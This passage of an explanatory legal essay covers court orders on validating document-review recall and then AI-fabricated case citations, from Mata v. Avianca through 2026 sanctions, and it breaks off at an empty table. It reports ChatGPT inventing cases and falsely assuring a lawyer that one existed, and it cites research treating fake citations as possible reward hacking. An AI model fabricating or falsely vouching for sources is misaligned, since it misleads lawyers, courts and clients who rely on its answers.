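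In *Valsartan* (2020), a case about blood-pressure drugs, the judge ordered disclosure because a defendant had broken an agreement. A court order required the parties to disclose any use of TAR in good time, but the defendant raised the subject more than a year later. The two sides nearly agreed on a protocol, but the defendant refused to let the plaintiffs see 5,000 documents that the software had predicted were non-responsive. It told the court it was abandoning TAR, used it anyway, and then asked permission to stop reviewing the low-ranked documents. The judge imposed the protocol the defendant had rejected, which let the plaintiffs examine 5,000 documents of their choice.

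*City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018) went further by not requiring the plaintiffs to show a deficiency or a broken agreement first. In this drug-pricing case, the defendants were using keywords without TAR, and the plaintiffs wanted them to sample the null set after production and hand over any responsive documents they found. The judge agreed, writing that "[v]alidation and quality assurance are fundamental principles to ESI production". The defendants said this would be too expensive but gave no evidence. The judge ordered the usual sample of about 2,400 documents, which one person reading 100 an hour could finish in three working days.

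The *Rockford* order also avoids much of the usual objection to disclosure, because the defendants would read the sample themselves and hand over only responsive documents, which they owed the plaintiffs anyway. But the plaintiffs had to trust the defendants' judgment of what was responsive.

Courts differ on whether a party must validate its search. In *Diisocyanates*, Francis treated validation as part of the reasonable inquiry that Rule 26(g) requires, for keyword searches as well as TAR. But in *Independent Living Center v. City of Los Angeles* (2014), the court did not require the city to check the quality of its results, and told the plaintiff to pay half the cost if it wanted a check. In *Jim Hawk Truck-Trailers v. Crossroad* (2022), a South Dakota court decided without a recall estimate that more review would be disproportionate, based on several factors, including the share of the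 last 2,000 documents that were responsive.

### Orders in 2024 and 2025

Several recent orders require parties to disclose their results without giving the other side control over the search. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by book authors, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ruled in July 2024 that each side must disclose its keywords. He refused the authors' request for a say in choosing OpenAI's keywords, citing the "specter of too many future delays and disputes". According to Sidley, he also required each producing party to take reasonable steps to validate its review and disclose its end-to-end recall. The other side could make reasonable requests for more information about the validation.

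The two sides had also argued about sample size. The authors wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of two points, and OpenAI wanted 95% with a margin of five. Under the standard formula, the authors' proposal requires a sample of about 3,400 documents and OpenAI's requires 385. Illman told each party to disclose how it had arrived at its figure, but did not choose between them.

In March 2024, the judge handling passengers' sexual assault claims against Uber ordered disclosure of recall and prevalence but declined to set a percentage for either, according to Ahmadia and colleagues. With both figures, an opposing party can estimate how many responsive documents are missing. If a party reports 80% recall in a collection of one million documents with 1% prevalence, about 2,000 responsive documents are missing. At 10% prevalence, the same recall would leave about 20,000 missing.

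In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a lawsuit by artists over an image generator, the artists wanted to know the defendants' keywords before any search began. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, considered that an unnecessary restraint and required disclosure "[a]t the appropriate time" instead. Under the order, a party that wants to use TAR must first try to agree on a separate protocol with the other side and take any disagreement to the court.

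The *Andersen* order also makes it easier to question a search later. The requesting party needs only a "specific, tangible concern" about a method or keyword to demand a meeting, and the producing party must then supply whatever information is needed to evaluate that concern. The judge quoted the Sedona guidance, whose test calls for evidence of a material failure, but under her test a requesting party could ask for the information before it can prove that anything is missing.

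American law still sets no general recall threshold. An April 2025 opinion in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation describes a validation protocol, according to Ahmadia and colleagues, but such a protocol binds only the parties. A requesting party's access to the figures therefore depends heavily on the judge and on what it negotiated at the start. It receives the end-to-end recall automatically under an order like *Tremblay*, but under the approach in *Kaye* it must first find a gap without the data that would reveal one.

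## 2023 and 2024: Mata v. Avianca and the first fabricated citations

While judges were still arguing over who could see recall figures, lawyers began filing briefs researched with ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, District Judge Castel fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He called the situation unprecedented, but similar cases soon followed. *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counted 13 such cases in the year to January 2024.

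### How a language model produces a false citation

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text based on the text so far. It learns what is likely from an enormous number of documents, including court opinions. Case citations in those documents have a regular form: two names separated by "v.", a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of reports, a page number, and the court and year. A model can learn this form well, but generating text does not involve looking anything up.

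The best-known fabricated case in *Mata* was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). Volume 925 of that series does contain decisions from 2019, but page 1339 is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, an unrelated decision by a different court.

A citation's page numbers are harder to learn than its form because they are arbitrary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why arbitrary facts cause errors. Suppose a model is used to sort statements into true and false, and a statement counts as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts. If no pattern separates the true statements from the false ones, the model sorts badly, so it must also write falsehoods. For example, if 20% of the birthdays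 in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The page number of a little-known decision is a similar kind of fact.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often discourages this, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, compared with zero for "I don't know".

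Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions, a third of them about US federal case law, to several versions of openly available models. In versions that had the later training, asking for citations raised the estimated share of responses with a false or unsupported citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect. Naboulsi suspects that training rewards answers that merely look well sourced, but acknowledges that the models may just be following the instruction to cite. The experiment did not include the leading commercial models.

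Newer models still fabricate citations. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 35.3% of responses from five models released in 2026 contained an invented reference.

### Why the same model cannot confirm a case

Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research in *Mata*, eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases.

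That reply added almost no evidence that *Varghese* was real, because it came from the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge, in a conversation that already treated the case as real. A chatbot connected to a legal database can do better, but the evidence then comes from the decision in the database, which the lawyer still has to open.

Repeated questions can help a little if they are indirect. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) describes a way to detect invented references without outside tools. One version asks a model several times who wrote a cited work and treats inconsistent answers as a warning. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), such checks reduced the rate of false references by only 20% to 30%.

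Agreement between different models is better evidence that a reference is real, because different models are less likely to invent the same one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models on academic references and found that accuracy was 16.5% overall but 95.6% for references that at least three models gave. More than one in 25 of those references was still wrong, whereas looking up a case would have shown whether it existed.

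### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, filed the case in state court, and Avianca moved it to a federal court where Schwartz could not practice. Peter LoDuca, Schwartz's colleague of more than 25 years, became the lawyer of record, while Schwartz continued to do the work.

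In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine". When he first asked it to argue the point, the response cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated descriptions of cases that did not exist.

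LoDuca signed the resulting brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1. He had checked its style and grammar but had not read any of the cases. Schwartz had only the excerpts that ChatGPT had generated.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but he testified that he still thought ChatGPT must be finding the cases somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed."

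Castel could not find several of the cases either. On April 11 and 12 he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming that he was on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away.

On April 25 LoDuca filed a sworn statement that Schwartz had written. He attached copies or excerpts of eight decisions, six of which ChatGPT had invented. He said he could not find a ninth decision, *Zicherman*, which the invented *Varghese* opinion cited. *Varghese* first described a claim over one man's death, then another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

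On May 4 Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned. The lawyers first admitted on May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT. Schwartz wrote that he had used it to "supplement" his research, but at a hearing on June 8 he conceded that ChatGPT had been his research rather than a supplement to it. He also testified that he had searched for the full *Varghese* decision and could not find it.

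Castel made the two lawyers and their firm jointly responsible for the $5,000 penalty. He also ordered them to send letters about the sanctions to Mata and to every judge named as the author of an invented opinion. Avianca had not asked for its legal costs, so he did not award any.

### Which conduct showed bad faith

Castel had to find bad faith because he had raised the question of sanctions himself. When an opponent moves for sanctions, unreasonable conduct is enough, because the lawyers first get 21 days to withdraw the brief. They get no such grace period when the judge acts alone, so the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, requires bad faith in those cases. Castel held that a lawyer can act in bad faith by knowingly making a false statement or by deliberately avoiding the truth.

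Castel based the finding against Schwartz on what he did after the first filing. Schwartz had not told the court that he could not find *Varghese*, had misdescribed ChatGPT as a supplement to his research, and had given conflicting accounts of when and why he asked it whether the case was real. Castel wrote that "[p]oor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable".

In LoDuca's case, Castel held that signing the March brief without any inquiry was itself an act of bad faith, especially since LoDuca knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. Castel also based his finding of bad faith on LoDuca's lie about the vacation and on the April statement, which LoDuca had sworn to without knowing whether it was true.

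The ruling on the March brief is hard to reconcile with Castel's test for deliberate avoidance, which requires a person to be aware that something is probably false and to avoid confirming it. On March 1 nobody had warned LoDuca about the cases. The later conduct is a firmer basis for the finding, because by then both Avianca and the court had questioned the cases. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca's reply or his April orders.

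### The argument under Rule 11

Apart from bad faith, Castel's reasoning about the March brief comes down to five steps:

1. Lawyers may use a reliable AI tool, just as they may use junior lawyers or databases.
2. By signing a brief, a lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it supports each legal contention.
3. An invented opinion is not existing law, and it does not support an argument for changing the law.
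4. Neither lawyer had read the decisions, and LoDuca had taken no other step to check the law.
5. The inquiry was therefore unreasonable, and the signature violated Rule 11.

The argument would apply equally if a careless assistant had made up the cases. It also does not justify punishing lawyers simply for being wrong, since Castel noted that an incorrect statement of law does not by itself violate Rule 11. Its most debatable assumption is that a reasonable inquiry includes reading the cases, which the rule does not expressly require. But the lawyers in *Mata* had not even established that the cases existed, so they would have failed a much less demanding standard.

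The conclusion is the same even if a lawyer sincerely believed that ChatGPT was a search engine. A search engine finds documents, and the lawyer still has to read them to learn whether they support the argument. The belief might show that the lawyer was honest, but the standard for a reasonable inquiry is objective.

Relying on a colleague is a better excuse, since the drafting committee's notes allow it when circumstances justify it. The *Mata* lawyers cited an earlier case in which a junior lawyer escaped sanctions after relying on a client's signed statement and the firm's files. Castel replied that the junior lawyer had no reason to suspect a falsehood. LoDuca, by contrast, knew Schwartz was working outside his field and then ignored Avianca's warning.

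In *United States v. Cohen*, Furman (2024) considered both excuses. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, was asking the court to end his post-prison supervision early. He found three supporting cases with Google Bard, a chatbot he took for a "super-charged search engine", and emailed them to his lawyer, David Schwartz (the opinion mentions no relation to the Schwartz in *Mata*). Schwartz thought they came from E. Danya Perry, a respected trial lawyer who had commented on a draft, and filed them without reading them. None of the cases existed. The prosecutors did not notice, but Perry did when she formally joined the case, and she told the court.

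Furman called Schwartz's conduct "certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent", but imposed no sanction because he believed Schwartz's explanation and found no bad faith. Rule 11 does not strictly apply in criminal cases, so he used its standards by analogy. He also imposed no penalty on Cohen, who had lost his license to practice law and, as a client, was entitled to trust his lawyer to check the cases.

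Castel's and Furman's rulings are easier to reconcile if the decisive difference is what the lawyers did once they had reason to doubt the cases. Schwartz learned of the problem only when Furman ordered him to explain it, and Furman accepted that Schwartz would have withdrawn the citations immediately had he known. Castel's opinion can suggest that signing without any inquiry is always bad faith, but under that rule Furman would have had to reach the opposite result.

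*Cohen* also shows a gap in the rule. A lawyer who fails to make a reasonable inquiry can still avoid a penalty if the judge acts without a motion and finds no bad faith, or if an opponent files a motion and the lawyer withdraws the brief within 21 days. By then, the opponent may already have spent hours looking for the cited cases.

### Park v. Kim

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit made the duty to read explicit in *Park v. Kim* (2024). Minhye Park was appealing the dismissal of her lawsuit, which Bloomberg's *NY Lawyer Faces Possible Sanctions for Citing Phony ChatGPT Case* describes as a medical malpractice claim. Her lawyer, Jae Lee, cited only two decisions in the reply brief, and the judges could not find one of them. When they ordered Lee to produce it, she said she could not.

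Lee explained that she had spent considerable time looking for a case to support what she considered an uncontroversial point about using the minimum wage to calculate an injured worker's compensation. She found none and turned to ChatGPT, which had previously helped her with an antique furniture key. Her failed search should have made her more suspicious of a case that supported her point exactly.

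The court held that Rule 11 requires lawyers at least to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. The judges could think of "no other way" to ensure that existing law supports an argument. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists by searching a database, but has to read the case to know whether it supports the sentence citing it.

Lee had suggested that the court advise lawyers to be careful with the new technology. The judges noted that several courts were adopting rules on AI, but said a licensed lawyer did not need such a rule to know that filings must be accurate. They referred Lee to the court's Grievance Panel, which investigates lawyers' conduct, and told her to give Park a copy of the ruling, translated into Korean if necessary. They did not fine Lee or conclude that she had acted in bad faith. They also upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit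 on unrelated grounds, because Park had repeatedly disobeyed discovery orders.

A judge at the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the court that decided *Mata*, now cites *Park* in a practice rule. The rule permits AI tools but warns that "unqualified reliance" on them may produce filings full of fabricated case law.

### Kruse v. Karlen

In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), Jonathan Karlen represented himself before the Missouri Court of Appeals, appealing a judgment for Molly Kruse over unpaid wages. His brief contained 24 case citations, and the court listed the 22 that were fictitious. Some should have looked suspicious even to a layperson, such as *Smith v. ABC Corporation* and *Jones v. XYZ Company*. Five of the 22 combined a real case name with a false citation. The other two citations in the brief were genuine, but the decisions did not support Karlen's argument.

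Karlen apologized and said he had hired an online "consultant" who claimed to be a California lawyer and charged less than 1% of what a lawyer would have cost. He said he did not know the consultant would use AI. The court expressed sympathy for people who cannot afford a lawyer but held him to the same standard as lawyers, because he had submitted the brief in his own name and Missouri's rules require the same certification as Rule 11. Unlike Cohen, who could rely on the lawyer who filed his motion, Karlen was the only person in the case responsible for his brief.

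The court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 toward Kruse's legal fees, partly because of the invented cases. Karlen had also left out a required appendix, an adequate statement of facts and a proper list of the errors he wanted the court to correct, and the judges thought his appeal had no merit. The payment was twice the *Mata* penalty, but it compensated Kruse for a frivolous appeal, so comparing the two amounts does not show how seriously each court viewed the invented cases.

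The judges rejected Karlen's excuse, quoting a 2023 article that Maura Grossman, the special master in *Broiler*, had written with two colleagues. The article said that a false citation is a false statement to the court, and that "[i]t does not matter if [generative A.I.] told you so".

### Why no judge asked for an error rate

None of the judges in these four cases asked how often ChatGPT or Bard invents citations, although courts had been discussing recall in technology-assisted review for a decade. In document review, reviewers check a sample because the null set is too large to read, but a brief has few enough citations to check each one, and the judges learned more that way than they would have from an error rate. Castel needed copies of nine decisions, and the Missouri court could list every false citation in a table.

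Rule 11 also has no equivalent to Rule 26(g)'s allowance for omissions. A production that misses a fifth of the responsive documents may be reasonable, but a lawyer cannot defend a brief that cites fabricated cases by showing that most of its cases are real.

Even a low error rate would not justify skipping the check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reporter number. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false citation in a brief with 20 would be 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, where p is the error rate:

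| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | about 25% | 99.7% |
| Best GPT-4o model, 2024 | 1.23% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1, 2025 | 6.57% | 74% |

Real errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would make these chances somewhat lower. But even the best model in the test would put a false citation in many briefs, and no one could tell which ones from its average error rate.

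Lawyers still need a reliable source to check against. They routinely trust Westlaw's text of a decision without comparing it with the printed volume, because they expect errors to be very rare. Castel approved of using "a reliable artificial intelligence tool" but did not say how reliable it must be. He did not need to, because Schwartz had confirmed only two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's research service and had looked for *Varghese* without finding it.

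## 2025 and 2026: more cases and heavier sanctions

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, found little data on how often people filed AI-invented material in court, so he began collecting court decisions on such filings. By late December his database held an estimated 712 decisions from around the world, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on November 23, 2026. Penalties also grew. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge observed that they usually ran from $1,500 to $5,000, and within a year an Oregon judge had ordered two lawyers to pay a combined $110,204.

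### What the database counts

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on material the AI invented. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most entries involve invented cases, and others involve false quotations, misdescribed authorities or fake exhibits.

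Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database file on October 12, 2026. Of 587 American entries involving a lawyer, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment of more than $1. The median payment was $3,000, counting both fines and awards of the opponent's legal fees.

People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59%. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026 when Vaquill counted.

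In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, looked up the lawyers involved in 114 American decisions issued up to October 2025. Of their 129 law offices, half were solo practices, another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers, and two had more than 1,000. Pfefferkorn notes that small practices dominate the American profession, so these figures do not show that lawyers in them misuse AI more often than others. Five lawyers appeared more than once, including one whom courts criticized in four cases within 30 days.

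Courts identified the AI tool in only 34 of the 114 decisions. Eighteen involved ChatGPT, but six involved tools from Westlaw and three involved tools from Lexis, so paying for a specialist legal product did not remove the risk.

### Why the count is not a rate

Nobody can calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because the numbers of such filings and of false citations are both unknown. A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. He thinks his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

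Without the number of AI-drafted briefs filed, it is impossible to tell whether the risk per brief is rising or falling. Suppose that people file 10,000 of these briefs in one quarter and judges find invented cases in 2% of them, which produces 200 decisions. If the number of briefs later rises to 40,000 and the rate falls to 0.5%, the database still gains 200 decisions, although each brief is only a quarter as likely to lead to one.

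The number of cases appears to have fallen during 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years, but the database held only about 712 cases in late December 2025. If the quarterly figures are based on the date of the decision, he found roughly 230 of the older cases later, and the counts for the latest quarters will also grow.

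The database grew by about five cases a day between May 17 and October 10, 2026, and by about three and a half a day from then until November 23. This suggests a real slowdown, although Charlotin may have been searching less. He had told Bloomberg Government in December that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much".

### Penalties meant to deter

Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama made the fullest judicial argument for going beyond fines in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, had sued a former head of the state prison system, who was represented by a large firm, Butler Snow. In May 2025 the firm's lawyers filed two motions containing five false citations. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points about discovery and added them without checking any.

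Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves and two colleagues, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give copies of her decision to every lawyer at their firm and to the clients, opponents and judges in all their pending cases.

Manasco first had to identify a power that allowed her to punish the lawyers. Rule 11 excludes discovery motions because the drafting committee expected Rules 26 and 37 to cover misconduct in them, but she concluded that those rules did not cover false statements of law. She therefore used the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. Reeves had ignored his firm's policy and judges' repeated public warnings, and she called this "recklessness in the extreme", equivalent to bad faith. Furman had treated a similar failure to check as negligence in *Cohen* a year earlier,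 but by 2025 it was much harder for lawyers to plead ignorance of the risk.

Butler Snow pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called that "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to treat it as a reason for a lighter penalty. She reasoned that leniency would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of the law to let AI supply the citations.

She also reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be "so many cases to cite." This argument is weaker, because nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the fines, and two of those she listed came after the motions in her own case. The lawyers' own conduct was better evidence. They had warnings, a firm policy, access to the best legal databases and reputations to protect, and they still did not check their citations. A fine would also have left their business with the state intact,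 because Alabama's attorney general still wanted the head of their team as his lawyer, whereas removing them from the case did not depend on the client's reaction.

Oregon's courts instead set a fine for each false item. In December 2025, in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio*, the Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $2,000: $500 for each of two invented citations and $1,000 for an invented quotation. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, wrote that the formula turned sanctions into "predictable costs".

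Nine days later, federal magistrate judge Mark Clarke applied the formula in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) describes his orders in detail. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, had filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and false quotations from eight real authorities. The fine was $15,500 (15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000).

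Clarke did not think this was enough, because "[a]ttorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living." If courts catch half of all invented cases, for example, a $500 charge has an expected cost of $250 per case, which could be less than the value of the research time saved. He also made the plaintiffs' lawyers pay $94,704 of the defendants' legal fees and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, partly because of unrebutted evidence that Joanne Couvrette, one of the plaintiffs, had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. According to the ABA Journal, he wrote that the silence of Couvrette and Brigandi was revealing.

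The $110,204 total is the largest American amount in Charlotin's database, but a penalty deters less if it goes unpaid. Brigandi still owed the $15,500 in June 2026, six months after the fine, and Clarke ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt. Brigandi replied that he had never used AI and asked the court to drop the sanctions. In July the plaintiffs appealed later rulings in the case.

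Most of the other large amounts are also fee awards. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a federal judge in Alabama ordered the lawyer Franklin Eaton to pay $55,597 for the time the defense had spent on his misstatements of law. The order, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), also referred him to the judges of the state's southern federal district for review. An Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay their opponents a combined $59,500. Bloomberg Government attributes the largest awards to opponents who have learned to ask for their costs. Couvrette's fine was roughly three times the $5,000 fine in *Mata*, but comparing the full $110,204 with that fine exaggerates how much harsher the punishment became, because fee awards compensate the opponent for its work.

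Federal appeals courts' sanctions for fabricated citations varied widely in early 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided in February, the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) fined a lawyer $2,500. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit (Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee) fined two lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay the other side's fees on appeal.

In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit also dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw. The court warned in April that the risk of error remains even when "trusted legal technology providers" sponsor a tool.

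### Repetition and candor

Judges have imposed some of the harshest penalties on lawyers who kept filing invented cases after a warning. *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in New York, arose from the theft and resale of trademarked children's toys. Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief that cited at least thirteen nonexistent cases and eight real ones that did not contain the passages he quoted from them. Another party's lawyer sent him a list of every error. *Judge Defaults Trademark Defendant For Counsel's Repeated Citations To Fake Cases* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge entered a default against Affable in February 2026, after repeated warnings. A default means that the defendant loses without a trial on liability. The court added nearly $39,000 in fees in October.

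A default stops the misconduct in that case, but the client bears most of the harm. A client who did nothing wrong would have to sue the lawyer to recover the loss. In *Couvrette*, Clarke at least had evidence that a client had helped create the problem.

In *O'Shea v. Novak* (2025), a lawyer had used invented legal authority in eight related cases. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed the four cases before it but allowed the plaintiffs to refile them. The lawyer had to pay $85,568 in fees.

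Oregon's Supreme Court dismissed a petition whose supporting papers cited nonexistent cases. According to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026), the court first gave the plaintiffs a chance to resubmit their papers. Less than 12 hours later, they filed a declaration citing at least four more cases that do not appear in the state's reports.

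Courts can punish lawyers more severely for dishonesty about invented citations than for the citations themselves. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. They had filed a "motion to correct" their brief without disclosing that AI had invented the authorities. The judges said the penalty was severe because of this "repeated failure of candor" and held that quietly replacing a fake case with a real one does not count as disclosure. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit likewise wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

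A lawyer suspended by a single court can still work elsewhere, but a state's highest court can take away the license to practice in that state. The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer in an AI citation case on November 24, 2026. Under Ohio's rules, a lawyer suspended indefinitely must wait at least two years before seeking reinstatement. In an early discipline case in 2023, a Colorado judge suspended a lawyer who had falsely blamed an intern. The suspension was for a year and a day, but the judge required him to serve only 90 days.

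Judges disagree about whether the consequences a lawyer has already suffered should reduce the sanction. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that a former federal prosecutor had knowingly filed invented quotations and had not been candid about it. It limited the penalty to a public reprimand because of the professional consequences he had already faced. Manasco did not treat embarrassing press coverage as a reason for leniency toward the Butler Snow lawyers, reasoning that courts should not leave professional discipline to the media.

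### Who answers within a team

False citations often pass through several lawyers, each of whom assumes that another has checked them. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, William Cranford wrote and signed the motions. When Reeves sent back a draft with new citations, Cranford corrected grammar and typos but did not look up the cases, because he did not normally check what his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, assumed that whoever added a citation had verified it. He skimmed one motion for at most about fifteen minutes and did not read the other.

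Manasco sanctioned all three, though only Reeves knew that the citations came from ChatGPT. The judge wrote that even a "spot check" by Cranford would have revealed the problem. Relying on a colleague can be reasonable, but here nobody had checked the citations.

Manasco released two other lawyers whose names appeared on the motions, because they had not worked on them. She also released the firm, which had required written permission and full checks for AI research since June 2023. After the fabrications came to light, the firm paid another firm to examine more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the team's filings, and the review found no more fabrications. That result also reassured Manasco that she did not need to suspend the three lawyers from practicing in her court.

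Michael Wilner, a special master in California, had reached almost the opposite result two months earlier in *Lacey v. State Farm*. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, who used it in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the research, and about nine of the 27 citations were wrong. The brief nearly persuaded Wilner. When he questioned two of the citations, the lawyers filed a revised brief that still contained errors. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, mostly for his own fees, but did not penalize any individual lawyer.

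The two rulings can be reconciled by considering who could have prevented the mistake. Butler Snow had a working policy that a partner broke, whereas the two firms in *Lacey* had no effective check on the error as it passed between them. In November 2025, a bankruptcy judge in Alabama also treated a lawyer and her employer differently. He reprimanded a former Gordon Rees lawyer who had "doubled down, tripled down, and quadrupled down" on unsupported arguments, but did not sanction the firm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025).

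Courts can also sanction local counsel. When a lawyer from another state gets permission to appear in a single case, courts often require a local lawyer to join as well. In *Couvrette*, the local lawyer, Timothy Murphy, did not sign the briefs, gave the first one a cursory look three days after Brigandi filed it, and never reviewed the later ones. Clarke made him pay 15% of the fee award, or $14,206, under a local rule requiring such lawyers to "meaningfully participate".

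Clarke punished Murphy for providing no oversight at all, but did not hold that local counsel must ordinarily verify the lead lawyer's citations. A Florida court had gone further in *Versant Funding* (May 2025), sanctioning local counsel for filing a response without checking its citation, although they had no part in drafting it. In November 2026 a Delaware court fined two lawyers but not their local counsel.

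Relying on non-lawyers is harder to defend. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit held that a lawyer could not leave supervision of AI work to "staff".

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026), the court found both sides at fault. Opposing lawyers usually look for each other's mistakes, but that check is weak if both sides make the same one.

### English courts

England's High Court considered two cases together in June 2025. In *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey*, a junior barrister representing a man seeking housing from a London council cited five nonexistent cases. In *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank*, a claim for £89.4 million, 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had done the legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it.

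The judges in *Al-Haroun* found it extraordinary that a solicitor would depend on his client for legal research. The lawyer in *Cohen* avoided a penalty partly because he thought another lawyer had supplied the cases, but the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* knew that his client had supplied them. The court referred both the solicitor and the barrister to their professional regulators.

The court also held that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt, which can lead to prison. She denied using AI, but the judges did not accept her explanation. They decided not to start contempt proceedings because she was junior, had already been publicly criticised and may have been failed by her supervisors. They warned that their decision was not a precedent, and that they would consider referring a lawyer to the police in the most serious cases.

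The court held that guidance alone was not enough to prevent misuse, and that heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to ensure that lawyers follow it. In future cases, the court would ask whether they had done so. Manasco applied similar reasoning to Butler Snow.

### What raises or lowers a penalty

When judges explain how they chose a penalty, they repeatedly mention speed, honesty, repetition and harm. The following cases differ most in what the lawyers did after someone noticed the problem. The account of *Green Building* comes from *Parade of Horribles* (2026) in NWSidebar, a Washington State bar publication, and the other accounts come from Vaquill.

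| Case | False authority | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
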